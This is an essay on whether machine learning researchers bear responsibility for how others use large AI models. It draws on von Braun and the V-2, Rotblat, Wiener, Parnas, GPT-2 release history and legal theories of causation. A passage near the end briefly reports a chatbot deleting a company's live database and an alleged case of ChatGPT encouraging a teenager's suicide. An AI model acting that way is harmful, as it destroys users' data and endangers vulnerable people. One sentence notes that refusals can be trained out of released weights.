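# Are machine learning researchers responsible for how large AI systems are used?

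## The attitude, the song behind it, and the kinds of responsibility

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from data instead of following rules written by hand. Its largest models are compute-intensive systems, which need so much computing power to train that few organisations can afford it. Other people then use these models, often for purposes their makers never discussed. Philosophers, lawyers and researchers disagree about how far the makers are responsible for this downstream use, which includes whatever others do with a method, model or dataset once its makers have finished with it. Some researchers offer the disclaimer that they are not responsible at all, because their job is to make the system work and what happens next is somebody else's concern.

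A famous version of this attitude appears in *Wernher von Braun*, a song that the American mathematician and satirist Tom Lehrer recorded in 1965. It is about the German engineer who helped to develop the V-2 rocket for Nazi Germany and later led rocket development in the United States. Once the rockets are up, Lehrer's engineer asks, "who cares where they come down?", and adds, "That's not my department!" The joke is that, by saying "department", he treats a question about people killed in London as one about office organisation. He is right about the organisation, since other people did choose the targets. "I just build the rockets" is a paraphrase of the joke, used here as shorthand for the attitude, and does not quote any particular AI researcher.

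Lehrer accuses his engineer of opportunism, since the man can count down in German or English and is learning Chinese. Lehrer also accuses him of not caring where the rockets land. A researcher who works only for employers she admires is not an opportunist, but she may still believe the disclaimer, so the real von Braun's conduct does not settle whether the disclaimer is true.

Some AI researchers do hold this attitude. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his Oxford doctoral dissertation, Toby Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Several defended some form of the disclaimer, and he gives their reasons at length. It would be hard to find a better record of the argument, but the interviews were not a survey, so we can infer little from them about how common the view is. They also took place before chatbots became part of most people's lives.

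### From a research idea to use by strangers

GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in 2019, is a useful case because its makers publicly hesitated over releasing it.

Such a model begins with a research question, such as whether a change to a familiar design or training method will produce better results on standard tests. The researchers choose the question, but they work in a field where publication at a few prestigious conferences brings status and jobs, which favours questions that lead to a publishable improvement. Whoever controls the budget then makes the decisions about training. Researchers at the software company Salesforce estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $250,000; an estimate for its successor, GPT-3, was around $5 million.

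The makers then have to decide what to publish. The custom in the field is to write a paper, which reviewers judge on scientific merit, and to upload the code and trained model for anyone to download. OpenAI instead released smaller versions of GPT-2 first and held back the larger ones while its staff watched for misuse, including on anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It gave a few outside researchers limited access. Graduate students at Brown University who wanted to study the model did not get access, so they built their own copy and published it in full, which meant the decision was no longer OpenAI's alone. OpenAI eventually released every version.

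After that, strangers decide how the model is used. They can adapt a published model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data for a particular purpose of their choosing. The Salesforce researchers put the cost of fine-tuning BERT, another language model of the period, for a reading-comprehension test at only $3. A government may regulate the resulting product, but by then the model is everywhere. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin concluded that a lab which spends millions on training and then uploads the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has given away its only chance to shape how the model is used.

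The makers also decide how to release a model when they know least about what will follow. OpenAI trained CLIP, a 2021 model, to match images with captions, and its researchers worried that others would use it for surveillance. Outsiders found that they could pair CLIP with an image generator and steer the picture towards a written description. Robin said that this had not been one of the company's main concerns. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own machines and let customers send requests to it, so that the company could monitor what they did and forbid some of it. How much control the makers keep therefore depends on the form of release, which they choose.

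Unlike most scientists, an AI researcher who uploads a model releases the object of study itself, in working order. A zoologist who finds a new beetle might publish only photographs of it. Shevlane explains that researchers see the upload as something like a biologist's lab notebook, which other scientists need to check the result, but it also gives everyone else a free machine. He writes that AI systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people receive them as scientific knowledge before anyone treats them as possibly hazardous equipment. The contrast with other sciences is one of degree. Virologists have written papers on how to make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and computer security researchers have had to decide whether to publish the code of a worm. The United States government was involved in publication decisions in both fields, but Shevlane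 found no such involvement in AI at the time of his study.

Some researchers resist describing a model as a machine. The most senior researcher at a large industry lab told Shevlane that he could not think of a model that would do more harm than good, because knowledge is on balance a good thing. This position is more optimistic than the disclaimer, since it denies the harm instead of the responsibility. It also depends on treating a model as knowledge. Researchers mostly cannot explain what the billions of numbers in a model are doing, as Shevlane points out, and a user can run the model without understanding them. Dual use, meaning that the same research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, is therefore normal in the field. VentureBeat's *DeepMind scientist calls for ethical AI as Google faces ongoing backlash*, which covers a talk by the researcher Raia Hadsell, traces this to the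 generality of the methods. One interviewee told Shevlane that probably over half of AI research could be relevant to surveillance, and another laughed and said that in principle all of it could be.

### What "responsible" can mean

Whether the makers are responsible for all this depends on what "responsible" means. In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg each set out to catalogue the senses of responsibility. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) credits them with showing that earlier writers had often switched senses in the middle of an argument. People arguing about AI also switch senses this way.

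The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces Hart's example of a sea captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship. The captain has role responsibility, the duties that come with a post, because he is in charge of the safety of everyone aboard. He also has causal responsibility, because his drinking causes the loss of the ship. Causal responsibility alone does not imply blame, since a storm could also cause such a loss.

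To cover the other senses, suppose the captain survives and a court orders the shipping company to compensate the families. The company has legal responsibility, a liability the law imposes, even though its directors were ashore and had not been drinking. The captain has backward-looking responsibility, meaning he can be blamed for what happened. The company then appoints a new captain. She cannot be blamed for the wreck, but she has forward-looking responsibility, the duty to see that the next ship arrives.

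The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for blame that most accounts share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it; she must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences; and she must have acted freely. A researcher whose model is used in a stranger's fraud can dispute the control and the knowledge, often with good reason. Even if she is not to blame for the fraud, she may have had a duty to take precautions before it happened, just as the new captain has precautions to take despite being blameless for everything that has happened so far.

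People who defend the disclaimer often grant this without noticing. A doctoral student whom Shevlane calls Sam doubted that the person who made a technology has to work out the solution to its misuse, and thought that society as a whole has that job. But Sam also said that researchers should recognise and communicate the risks they create, because they are the experts, and that is a nontrivial forward-looking duty.

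There may also be a practical reason to keep blame and duty apart. According to *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper on innovators' duties, blaming people for product failures makes them less willing to learn about defects and to take responsibility for the future. The abstract calls this "evident", which is a little too strong, since the threat of blame also makes people careful. But if the paper is right, a critic who wants researchers to take more care has a reason to talk less about guilt.

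### Two things that "alignment" can mean

In AI research, alignment usually means the technical problem of making a model behave as its designers intend or, more ambitiously, in accordance with human values. One can also ask whether the research itself is aligned with human flourishing, which means people's lives going well as a whole and not merely escaping harm. That question is about what researchers choose to build, for whom, and on what terms they let others have it.

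Dent (2018) observed in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* that papers on AI ethics showed an admirable interest in teaching machines human values, but that this technical problem easily drew attention away from the more immediate matter of researchers' responsibility for their own work. Shevlane makes a related distinction between aligning models with human values and aligning the rules for sharing those models.

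A system can be aligned with its designers' intentions and still do harm. A V-2 that came down exactly where its launch crew aimed would have been better aligned, but worse to have built. A face-recognition system may do precisely what its designers intended for a police force that uses it to find dissidents. Aligning a model with human values instead would reduce the problem, because a model with good values might refuse such work. It would not eliminate the problem, because somebody still decides whether to release the weights, and whoever downloads them can try to train the refusals away.

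A list of hoped-for benefits also doesn't show that research is aligned with flourishing. Scott (2026), in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, calls it "sidepromising" when a paper develops a harmful technology and presents it in a good light by pointing to hypothetical future benefits. Sidepromising is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, because a researcher who takes credit in advance for the cures that strangers may find with her method has already accepted that downstream use reflects on her.

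### Three claims inside the disclaimer

"That's not my department" compresses at least three separate claims, and each has a serious version.

**The user is responsible.** Someone who turns a general-purpose model into a tool for fraud knows the purpose, picks the victims and could stop at any moment. The builder knows and controls none of this. The user is an intervening agent, a person whose free choice stands between the builder's act and the harm, and blaming the builder treats that adult as a mere link in a causal chain. There is also a political argument. A researcher whom Shevlane calls Frankie said that the remedy for misuse is to stop the use, which the research community cannot do, and called this "a policy problem". Perhaps the community should not have that power. In a University of Oxford podcast, a speaker retold the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of AI makers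 to asphalt engineers who recommend asphalt for gardens and beaches. The engineers know how to make asphalt but have no special knowledge of where roads should go. On this view, researchers who leave decisions about AI's use to voters and governments are being properly modest. Another interviewee, a professor, made a stronger claim than the argument needs, saying that a bomb is no more weighted towards harm than a pen, since everything depends on the society around it.

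**Someone else would build it anyway.** This argument, known as replaceability, can accept almost everything the critic says. The doctoral student whom Shevlane calls Elliot expected all their own work to be "pretty harmful" but carried on, reasoning, "If I don't do it, someone else would." The strongest version compares a future in which the researcher builds the system with one in which she refuses and a rival builds it. If the rival's system is as good and arrives a month later, she has given up her career to delay the system by a month. If the rival is less careful, her refusal has made things worse. The history of GPT-2 gave this argument some support. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two, and other groups did produce their own versions.

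**One contributor is too small to matter.** This argument differs from replaceability because it would hold even if nobody could take the researcher's place. Hundreds of people may contribute to a large model. Without one researcher's slightly better way of cleaning the data, the model would be slightly worse, but people would still use it for the same things, good and bad. If blame requires some control over the outcome, she had too little to be blamed. Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the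 investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* quotes a less charitable remark about the "plausible deniability" of having made only a small piece of the system.

These claims address different kinds of responsibility. The claim about users is mainly a defence against blame, and is compatible with a duty to take precautions. Replaceability mainly bears on what to do next, and a researcher who accepts it can still be blamed afterwards. Smallness challenges the causal link on which both blame and duty seem to rest. A researcher who wants to avoid both will probably need more than one of these claims, and they are not easy to combine. Fraudsters are replaceable too, and the employee who runs a surveillance system is usually one of many. Anyone who clears the builder because of replaceability or smallness has to explain why the same reasoning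 does not clear the user, who was supposed to bear the responsibility instead.

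## How far the comparison with rocket and bomb builders holds

Comparing AI researchers to the real Wernher von Braun means comparing them to someone much worse than the engineer in Tom Lehrer's song, who does not care where his rockets come down. Von Braun knew that his rockets would come down on cities, and he had seen the conditions in which prisoners built them.

### Von Braun's record

The V-2 was a ballistic missile that Germany fired mainly at London and Antwerp from September 1944. It killed a little over 5,000 people on the Allied side, but more people died making it. The historian Michael Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths to V-2 work at the Mittelwerk, an underground factory in central Germany where concentration camp prisoners assembled the rockets. He thinks the rest of the programme may have killed up to 10,000 more, though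 nobody has tried to count them.

Production went underground because British bombers struck Peenemünde, the army's rocket research centre on the Baltic, in August 1943. The SS brought prisoners from the Buchenwald camp to an old mine and made them blast new tunnels through the mountain. Through the first winter, they slept in the tunnels beside the blasting, with half-barrels for toilets. Guards shot or beat to death those who could not keep up. By the end of the winter, 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where death was certain.

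Von Braun was technical director at Peenemünde. He did not run the camp, and he had no part in decisions about prison labour before the air raid. But on 25 August 1943 he chaired the staff meeting that recommended building the missiles underground with camp prisoners, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers*. He later visited the Mittelwerk at least a dozen times, and in 1969 he testified that he had walked through the sleeping tunnels.

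He had also known from very early on that he was building weapons, because the army had been paying for his research since 1932. He joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and became an SS officer in 1940, each time after an invitation that would have been awkward to refuse, and by 1943 he was an SS major. In *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know*, Neufeld told Tedeschi that he had found no evidence that von Braun was an anti-Semite, but plenty that he was comfortable with the regime until late in the war. Von Braun wanted to travel into space himself, and the regime gave him 400 staff when he was 25 and 5,000 when he was 30.

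The most damaging document is a letter Wernher von Braun wrote on 15 August 1944, a few weeks before the V-2 attacks began. He reports that he went to Buchenwald to look for prisoners with technical skills and arranged with the camp's commandant to transfer them to the Mittelwerk. He also asks for small privileges, such as civilian clothes, for a French physics professor among the prisoners, so that the man will be more willing to work independently.

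In *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor* (2003), Stuhlinger and Neufeld argue over what this letter proves. Ernst Stuhlinger, a physicist who worked under von Braun, remembered him wanting to rescue the professor, Charles Sadron, and others like him by eventually moving them to Peenemünde. Sadron's memoir gives this some support. He bluntly refused von Braun's offer, but he thought von Braun's attitude "almost generous" and later learned that von Braun had tried several times to improve his situation. Neufeld calls Sadron's account the best evidence in von Braun's favour, and he concedes that nobody can definitively prove the transfer happened. But he argues that a person with good intentions can still share responsibility for an organisation's crimes because of his position in it. That is hard to dispute here, since whatever von Braun wanted for Sadron, he was recruiting labour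 for a factory whose conditions he had seen.

Tom Lehrer's song has Wernher von Braun say "that's not my department" about the people his rockets landed on. After the war, the real von Braun defended the use of the rockets, saying that building missiles for his country in wartime had been his duty. He disclaimed responsibility only for the factory, where people died making them. When a West German court questioned him in 1969 about the camp that supplied labor to the Mittelwerk, the underground rocket factory, he denied any personal responsibility and separated Peenemünde from the tunnels as far as he could, as Neufeld recounts in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis*.

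Lehrer could hardly have mentioned the Mittelwerk tunnels in his song, because the United States Army, which employed von Braun until 1960, had classified much of the information about the camp along with von Braun's SS rank. His SS membership became widely known only in 1984, seven years after his death. American obituaries almost never mentioned the Nazi Party and did not mention the Mittelwerk or the SS, according to the extract from Neufeld's biography in PBS's *Wernher von Braun's Legacy*.

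Neufeld thinks the song is wrong in one respect, because von Braun was an opportunist but not completely unprincipled. He writes that von Braun "sleepwalked into a Faustian bargain", accepting money and power to build rockets without thinking about whom he was building them for. By the time von Braun understood this, he had few choices left. The Gestapo had arrested him in March 1944, apparently for saying at a party that Germany would lose the war and that he would rather build a spaceship. Protesting about the prisoners would have been dangerous and probably useless. Neufeld therefore thinks von Braun was undeniably involved, but that people can debate how much he was to blame. He also points out that von Braun did not want to quit and worked day and night for the programme even after his arrest.

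### Scientists who rejected the disclaimer

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to take the secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that he could show most of it was invented, but he had to agree to tell people that he was going home because he was worried about his wife. He sailed on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary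 for the journal *Science*, that no other scientist left the project on moral grounds.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason he had, and he wondered why they stayed after it disappeared. The explanation he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and would discuss the bomb's use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat says these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that the majority were content to let others decide how their work would be used. That position matches the disclaimer almost word for word, although "majority" is his own impression, written down forty years later.

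J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, described the same curiosity in a remark people often quote against scientists. In 1954 a government board deciding whether to revoke his security clearance asked why he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and later stopped opposing it. He answered that the 1949 design had made little technical sense, whereas the 1951 design was "technically sweet". When scientists see something like that, he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

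This postpones responsibility rather than disclaiming it. A scientist who postpones accepts that the use of her work is partly her concern and plans to deal with it later, but there may be little time left by then. The physicists who waited for the bomb test in July 1945 had three weeks before Hiroshima, and a petition by Leo Szilard, one of the few physicists who tried to influence the decision to use the bomb, had no effect. An AI researcher who waits until the model works may have even less time if her laboratory uploads it as soon as the paper is ready.

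After the war, a scientist at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener had built a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war (Technology and Society, *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*), but he refused this request and made his reply public in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He granted that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks, but said Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so is not always innocent. He believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He concluded that if he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, he had to take responsibility for whom he gave information to.

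Wiener's premises were too strong. Guided missiles can also hit military targets, and a government may build a weapon to deter others and never fire it. With weaker premises, he might have had no duty to refuse this particular request, but he would still have had to decide whether to refuse it. Someone who uses the disclaimer denies having even that decision to make.

Wiener's refusal also had very little practical effect. The paper belonged to the government, which could supply a copy, and he admitted that his protest was only a matter of form. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, an article for a socialist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought that less scrupulous critics had beaten Wiener with more consistent logic. Wiener went further and said that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".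 That promise would have been hard to keep. By the following year, in the book excerpted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he was explaining to the public that a fast computer could serve as the central nervous system of automatic machinery in general, an idea that can be used in missiles as well as factories.

David Parnas, a computer scientist based in Canada, had advised the American military for more than a decade and did not object to weapons work in general. In May 1985, the Pentagon invited him onto a panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Panel members received $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Parnas resigned on 28 June and submitted eight essays with his letter. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas,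 1985) argues that nobody could ever trust the software. It would have to track targets whose behaviour was unknown before the attack, using whatever computers and sensors the enemy had not disabled. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and there would be no time during the attack to correct the errors that such programs always contain.

Other computer scientists disagreed with Parnas and his allies. SAILDART's *Statement on SDI*, a text from the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accuses the plan's critics of wishful thinking in being too ready to believe that computer science supported positions they held for other reasons. That is a fair warning to any expert who objects to a project on technical grounds, but it does not fit Parnas very well, since by his own account he had never before objected to defence research.

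Even if a researcher's only job is to make the system work, she is among the few people who can tell when it will not. If she keeps quiet, the public may rely on protection that it does not have. Parnas resigned partly because he thought the public was being misled. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he describes officers who saw their job as raising funds for the programme and thought peace and security were a matter for "some higher authority". Scientists who knew that the shield Reagan had described was not real told Parnas that the money was good for their laboratories.

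### Five points of comparison

The table sets these cases beside a researcher who trains a general-purpose model, meaning one that people can put to many different tasks.

| | V-2 (von Braun) | Atomic bomb (Rotblat) | Missile paper (Wiener) | Missile shield (Parnas) | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended purpose** | Weapon | Weapon, in Rotblat's mind a deterrent to Hitler | Research for the war effort; the company wanted it for missiles | Defence against nuclear missiles | Many tasks, most of them unspecified |
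| **Knowledge of use** | Knew that it was for attacking cities | Knew it was a bomb; learned that the intended enemy had changed | Expected attacks on civilians | Expected it to fail | Can foresee kinds of misuse, but not who will commit them |
| **Coercion** | Mild at first, severe by 1944 | Free to leave, but under suspicion and told to hide his reasons | None | None, though he expected to lose military contracts | Usually none beyond pay and career |
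| **Share of beneficial uses** | None as a weapon; the technology later served spaceflight | Deterrence, if it worked; the wider physics served medicine | None that he could conceive of for the missile | Large if it worked, which he thought impossible | Large |
| **Control after delivery** | None | None | Almost none; the government held the paper | None, beyond speaking out | None over uploaded weights; some over a model that the maker hosts |

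The comparison is unfair to the AI researcher in terms of intended purpose and knowledge. Von Braun wrote his letter about Buchenwald because he needed test equipment ready for the start of the attacks. A researcher who trains a language model can predict that somebody will use it for fraud, but she does not know who or when, and she would prefer that nobody did. She is more like the rocket engineer if her employer has sold the system to a customer whose plans she knows, such as a police force that wants to track dissidents.

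The comparison understates an AI researcher's responsibility, because she faces less coercion and her laboratory can keep more control over what it builds. Nobody will shoot her for objecting. If she dislikes what her employer is doing, she can usually resign, as some AI researchers have, at the expense of her income and career. Her laboratory can also keep some control over a model by hosting it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, whereas a rocket engineer has no control over a rocket after launch. Even von Braun, after his surrender in 1945, told reporters that deciding which of the victorious nations should have the rocket was a moral decision. An AI laboratory makes a similar decision whenever it chooses between releasing a model for download and hosting it.

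A critic therefore has no grounds for calling the AI researcher as guilty as von Braun. She is not serving a murderous regime, and nothing in her laboratory resembles the forced labour in the V-2 tunnels. Neufeld's point about sharing responsibility for an organisation's crimes applies to her only if her own organisation commits some, and a fraudster who downloads the model is not part of that organisation.

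The comparison with von Braun does hold for the way his choices narrowed. In 1932 he could have turned down the army's money and accepted a slower career, but by 1944 he could hardly have got out. An AI laboratory's choices narrow in a similar way, though nobody's life need be at stake. It can still change its plans before training, but it has fewer options once it has spent millions and almost none after uploading the weights. Researchers therefore have most influence at the start, which is also when an interesting technical problem gives them the best reason to put off discussing how the system will be used. AI projects are also divided into departments, as the rocket and bomb projects were, which lets everyone involved assume that someone else is thinking about the whole.

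### Most uses are civilian

A defender of AI research can object that the examples are slanted, because every one of them concerns a weapon or a defense against weapons. Most people who open a chatbot want help with a letter or some code. We would judge a rocket engineer differently if the rockets delivered mail on nearly every flight and hit a city only when a stranger stole one.

The critic could point out that von Braun's rockets also had a mixed purpose, but this is a weak objection because the V-2's benefits came years later, from other rockets. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward both the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade, and he calls the rocket "Janus-faced". The V-2 itself was an expensive way of dropping a one-ton bomb. With a general-purpose model,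 the same copy can help a student and a fraudster on the same afternoon, so the benefits count in its favour from the start.

The critic can better reply that we would still expect the engineer of the postal rocket to put a lock on the launch pad. A mixed purpose changes the engineer's duty but doesn't remove it. If a weapon has only one use, she mainly has to decide whether to take part, whereas she can work on a mostly useful product in good conscience but then has to think about who gets it, in what form, and what she will do when someone misuses it. Rotblat made a choice of this kind after the war. He had concluded that even pure research soon finds applications, so he stayed in nuclear physics and moved to its medical uses.

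Even a small share of harmful uses can be a large number. If people used a model a billion times and one use in ten thousand did serious harm, there would be 100,000 harmful uses. The defender can answer that the other 999,900,000 uses also count, and for most models that is probably a good reason to build them. It is a weaker reason to leave out a precaution that would prevent half the harm and inconvenience hardly anyone else. Some precautions, however, also shut out honest users. OpenAI's limits on access to GPT-2, for example, shut out graduate students who wanted to study it. In such cases, the researcher has to weigh the harm she prevents against the good she delays.

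## Whether responsibility passes to the user

If a stranger steals a mail rocket and fires it at a city, most people will blame the thief before the engineer. AI companies sometimes make a similar argument. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom in how they use AI and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool". Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado quote this remark in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025). They object that this view will lead people to look at the user's ethics and overlook the maker's safeguards when the tool does harm.

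Written out, the argument for clearing the builder looks like this:

1. The harm comes from another person's free and informed act.
2. Such an act ends the builder's responsibility for the harm.
3. Building the tool was not wrong in itself.

The last premise is there so that the argument does not also clear a man who makes letter bombs to order.

### Users who did not choose the harm

A fraudster who asks a model for a persuasive email acts freely and knows what he is doing, but many people who do harm with a model do not. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, describes programmers who connect a chatbot to their company's live database without checking its work, and then find that it has deleted the data. They are careless, but nobody chose the harm. Carlini, a security researcher at the AI company Anthropic, also describes a lawsuit in which two parents allege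 that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. If the allegation is true, the user was the victim, and the company could hardly say that responsibility had passed to him.

Some users also act freely on false information. A woman who follows wrong medical advice from a confident chatbot has made her own decision, but not an informed one. Maitra and colleagues complain that OpenAI deals with this problem by telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The warning does leave users better informed, but it would work better if the chatbot's answers sounded less confident.

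The argument can therefore clear the builder, at best, of deliberate misuse by competent adults. That still covers most fraud and most surveillance.

### Whether a later act ends the builder's responsibility

The classic account of how a later act can end responsibility comes from a 1959 book by H. L. A. Hart and the legal philosopher Antony Honoré. Honoré summarised the debate about it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Every event has countless conditions. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but investigators don't name oxygen as the cause. People who ask for the cause are looking for something abnormal, or for an action that someone took to bring about the result. When they trace a harm back to such an action, they usually stop there. Lawyers say the action broke the chain of causation, even though earlier events contributed to the harm.

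Honoré also explains why people might want such a limit. Without it, a student's success in an examination would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible, and nobody could regard an achievement as his own. The argument is attractive, but AI researchers who use it must also give up credit for what users achieve. If a chemist finds a drug with the help of a model, then under the same rule, the credit goes to the chemist. Researchers who sidepromise, Scott's term for pointing to hypothetical benefits, want the rule to apply only to harms.

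It is also unclear why blaming the later person should mean blaming the earlier one less, a problem the legal philosopher John Gardner raises in his own survey, also called *Causation in the Law*. If a gangster pays a killer, the killer contributes just as much to the death as he would have if the killing had been his own idea, so the gangster's part does not reduce the killer's. Similarly, in common-law courts, anyone who contributes substantially to an injury is usually liable for all of the damages, however many other people contributed.

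Courts do let some later acts end responsibility, and Gardner's examples suggest which ones. A burglar is probably not responsible if the police officer who comes to investigate steals the victim's wallet, because officers so rarely do that. Predictable misconduct need not end responsibility. In the *Dorset Yacht* case of 1970, a government department had sent young offenders on an outing to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. Gardner explains that the department could be responsible for the damage because the vandalism was the sort of thing one would expect. *Third Party Intervention in Tort* begins with a passage in which Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that the law had never treated human intervention as always breaking the chain of causation.

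The case applies only partly to AI, because the department had custody of the offenders and an AI laboratory does not have custody of its users. A closer comparison is Gardner's example of a man who sells a killer the gun for the murder. Criminal lawyers would call the killer the principal and the seller an accomplice, and the seller may be an accomplice even if the killer could easily have found another gun. But this presumably assumes that the seller knows what the buyer intends. A shop that sells a hunting rifle to a stranger is in a different position, and so is a laboratory that releases a general-purpose model.

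Gardner suggests that someone who gives others a reason to do something seems to bear more of the risk that they do it than someone who only gives them an opportunity. This further distinction favours the laboratory, because most models only provide opportunities. But a company that advertised an image generator by hinting at what customers could do with photographs of their colleagues would also be giving them a reason, and so would seem to bear more of the risk.

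Even someone who only supplies an opportunity has to consider predictable misuse, but it is hard to say what they should have predicted. In Honoré's example, a man wrongfully blocks a footpath, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. He seems responsible if she slips and falls in, but if a passer-by throws her in, most people would blame the passer-by. Under one theory, the man is responsible for any harm within the risk he created. Whether that includes her being thrown in depends on whether the risk was that she would fall into the canal or that she would end up in it by any means. An AI laboratory faces the same difficulty, since it can foresee fraud in general but not any particular fraud.

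One way to choose between the descriptions is to ask what a precaution is for. Honoré mentions a rule requiring employers to fence off dangerous machines. The rule exists to keep workers' bodies away from the machinery, so a worker whose mind has suffered from the noise cannot rely on it, even if a fence would have muffled the noise. By the same reasoning, if a laboratory ought to test whether its model helps with fraud, that is because people will use it for fraud, so a laboratory that skips the test cannot treat the fraud as a stranger's unforeseeable act.

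The premise that a user's free act ends the builder's responsibility is therefore too strong. The fraudster is usually the main culprit, and often the only person a court should punish. The law also has good reasons to limit liability that have little to do with moral blame. Honoré reports the worry that a moment's carelessness might otherwise make someone liable for massive losses. But a builder who escapes liability for that reason may still have been careless.

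### What the builder did

Whether building the tool was wrong in itself depends on how one describes the act. In Honoré's example, a motorist called Smith drives through a built-up area at sixty miles an hour and hits someone. "Smith drove a Mercedes" is true, but it doesn't help a court decide whether he was negligent. "She trained a language model" is just as unhelpful for judging a researcher who uploaded the weights a week after a colleague showed her that the model could write working malware, and who told nobody. A defender would be right to say that there is nothing wrong with training language models, but that description leaves out the colleague's warning and what she did after it.

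Building an AI system that poses an unreasonable risk can be wrong even if no user ever does harm with it. The law punishes unlawful possession of a firearm whether or not the owner shoots anyone, and a driver who speeds past a school does something wrong even if no child steps into the road. If the builder's fault is taking an unreasonable risk, she is at fault as soon as she takes it. A user's later free choice may affect how much harm follows, but it doesn't remove her fault.

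The philosopher of science Heather Douglas holds that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent about foreseeable harm. A reckless person knows that she is imposing an unreasonable risk and does so anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in her position would have noticed. A scientist who is neither reckless nor negligent may still cause harm, but she is not to blame for it.

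Douglas rejects what she calls the "old social contract for science". As The Irish Times described it in 2024, the contract separates basic science from applied research, frees basic scientists from responsibility, and gives them public money however industry uses their discoveries. She told the newspaper that she wanted clear "responsibility floors" instead, the main one being not to make the world worse. She also thought the uses of generative AI were overwhelmingly harmful, and that the scientists pushing it should show that it is beneficial or expect others to shut it down.

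This goes well beyond avoiding negligence, because a careful researcher can still make the world worse through bad luck. Douglas's judgement about the balance of uses is hard to accept if most people use chatbots to write letters and code, but her case for ordinary care does not depend on it. The people who build a technology can be negligent about its harms even if it does much more good than harm.

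The American physicist Percy Bridgman defended the opposing view in 1947, arguing that science needs autonomy and that scientists should not have to answer for everything society does with their discoveries. This view is stronger than Douglas's critics of the old contract sometimes allow. Nobody can trace all the consequences of a new idea, and a researcher who tried would probably avoid the most interesting ideas. She also has no mandate to decide for the public what it may know.

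But the duty to avoid negligence requires her to consider only the consequences that a reasonable person in her position would foresee, and to take only the precautions whose benefits justify the burden. Drivers have a similar duty and don't complain that they have lost their autonomy. Taking some care may also protect scientists' autonomy, because if they refuse to think about foreseeable harm, somebody else will have to, and an official who reviews every experiment would restrict them far more than their own judgement does.

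The Irish Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, used to answer questions about the dangers of AI by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet problems. He no longer does so, and admits that he did not take ethical concerns seriously enough when he worked at Google.

### What computer-vision researchers could have foreseen

Negligence depends on foreseeability, so it matters how much researchers can know about how others will use their work. In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (Matuschak, 2023), the designer Andy Matuschak doubts that Gutenberg had any idea of the suffering that printing would cause. He contrasts Gutenberg with the inventors of self-driving cars, who know some of the harm they will cause, since the cars would put drivers out of work. However, it is easier to predict what a car will do than what strangers will do with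 a published method.

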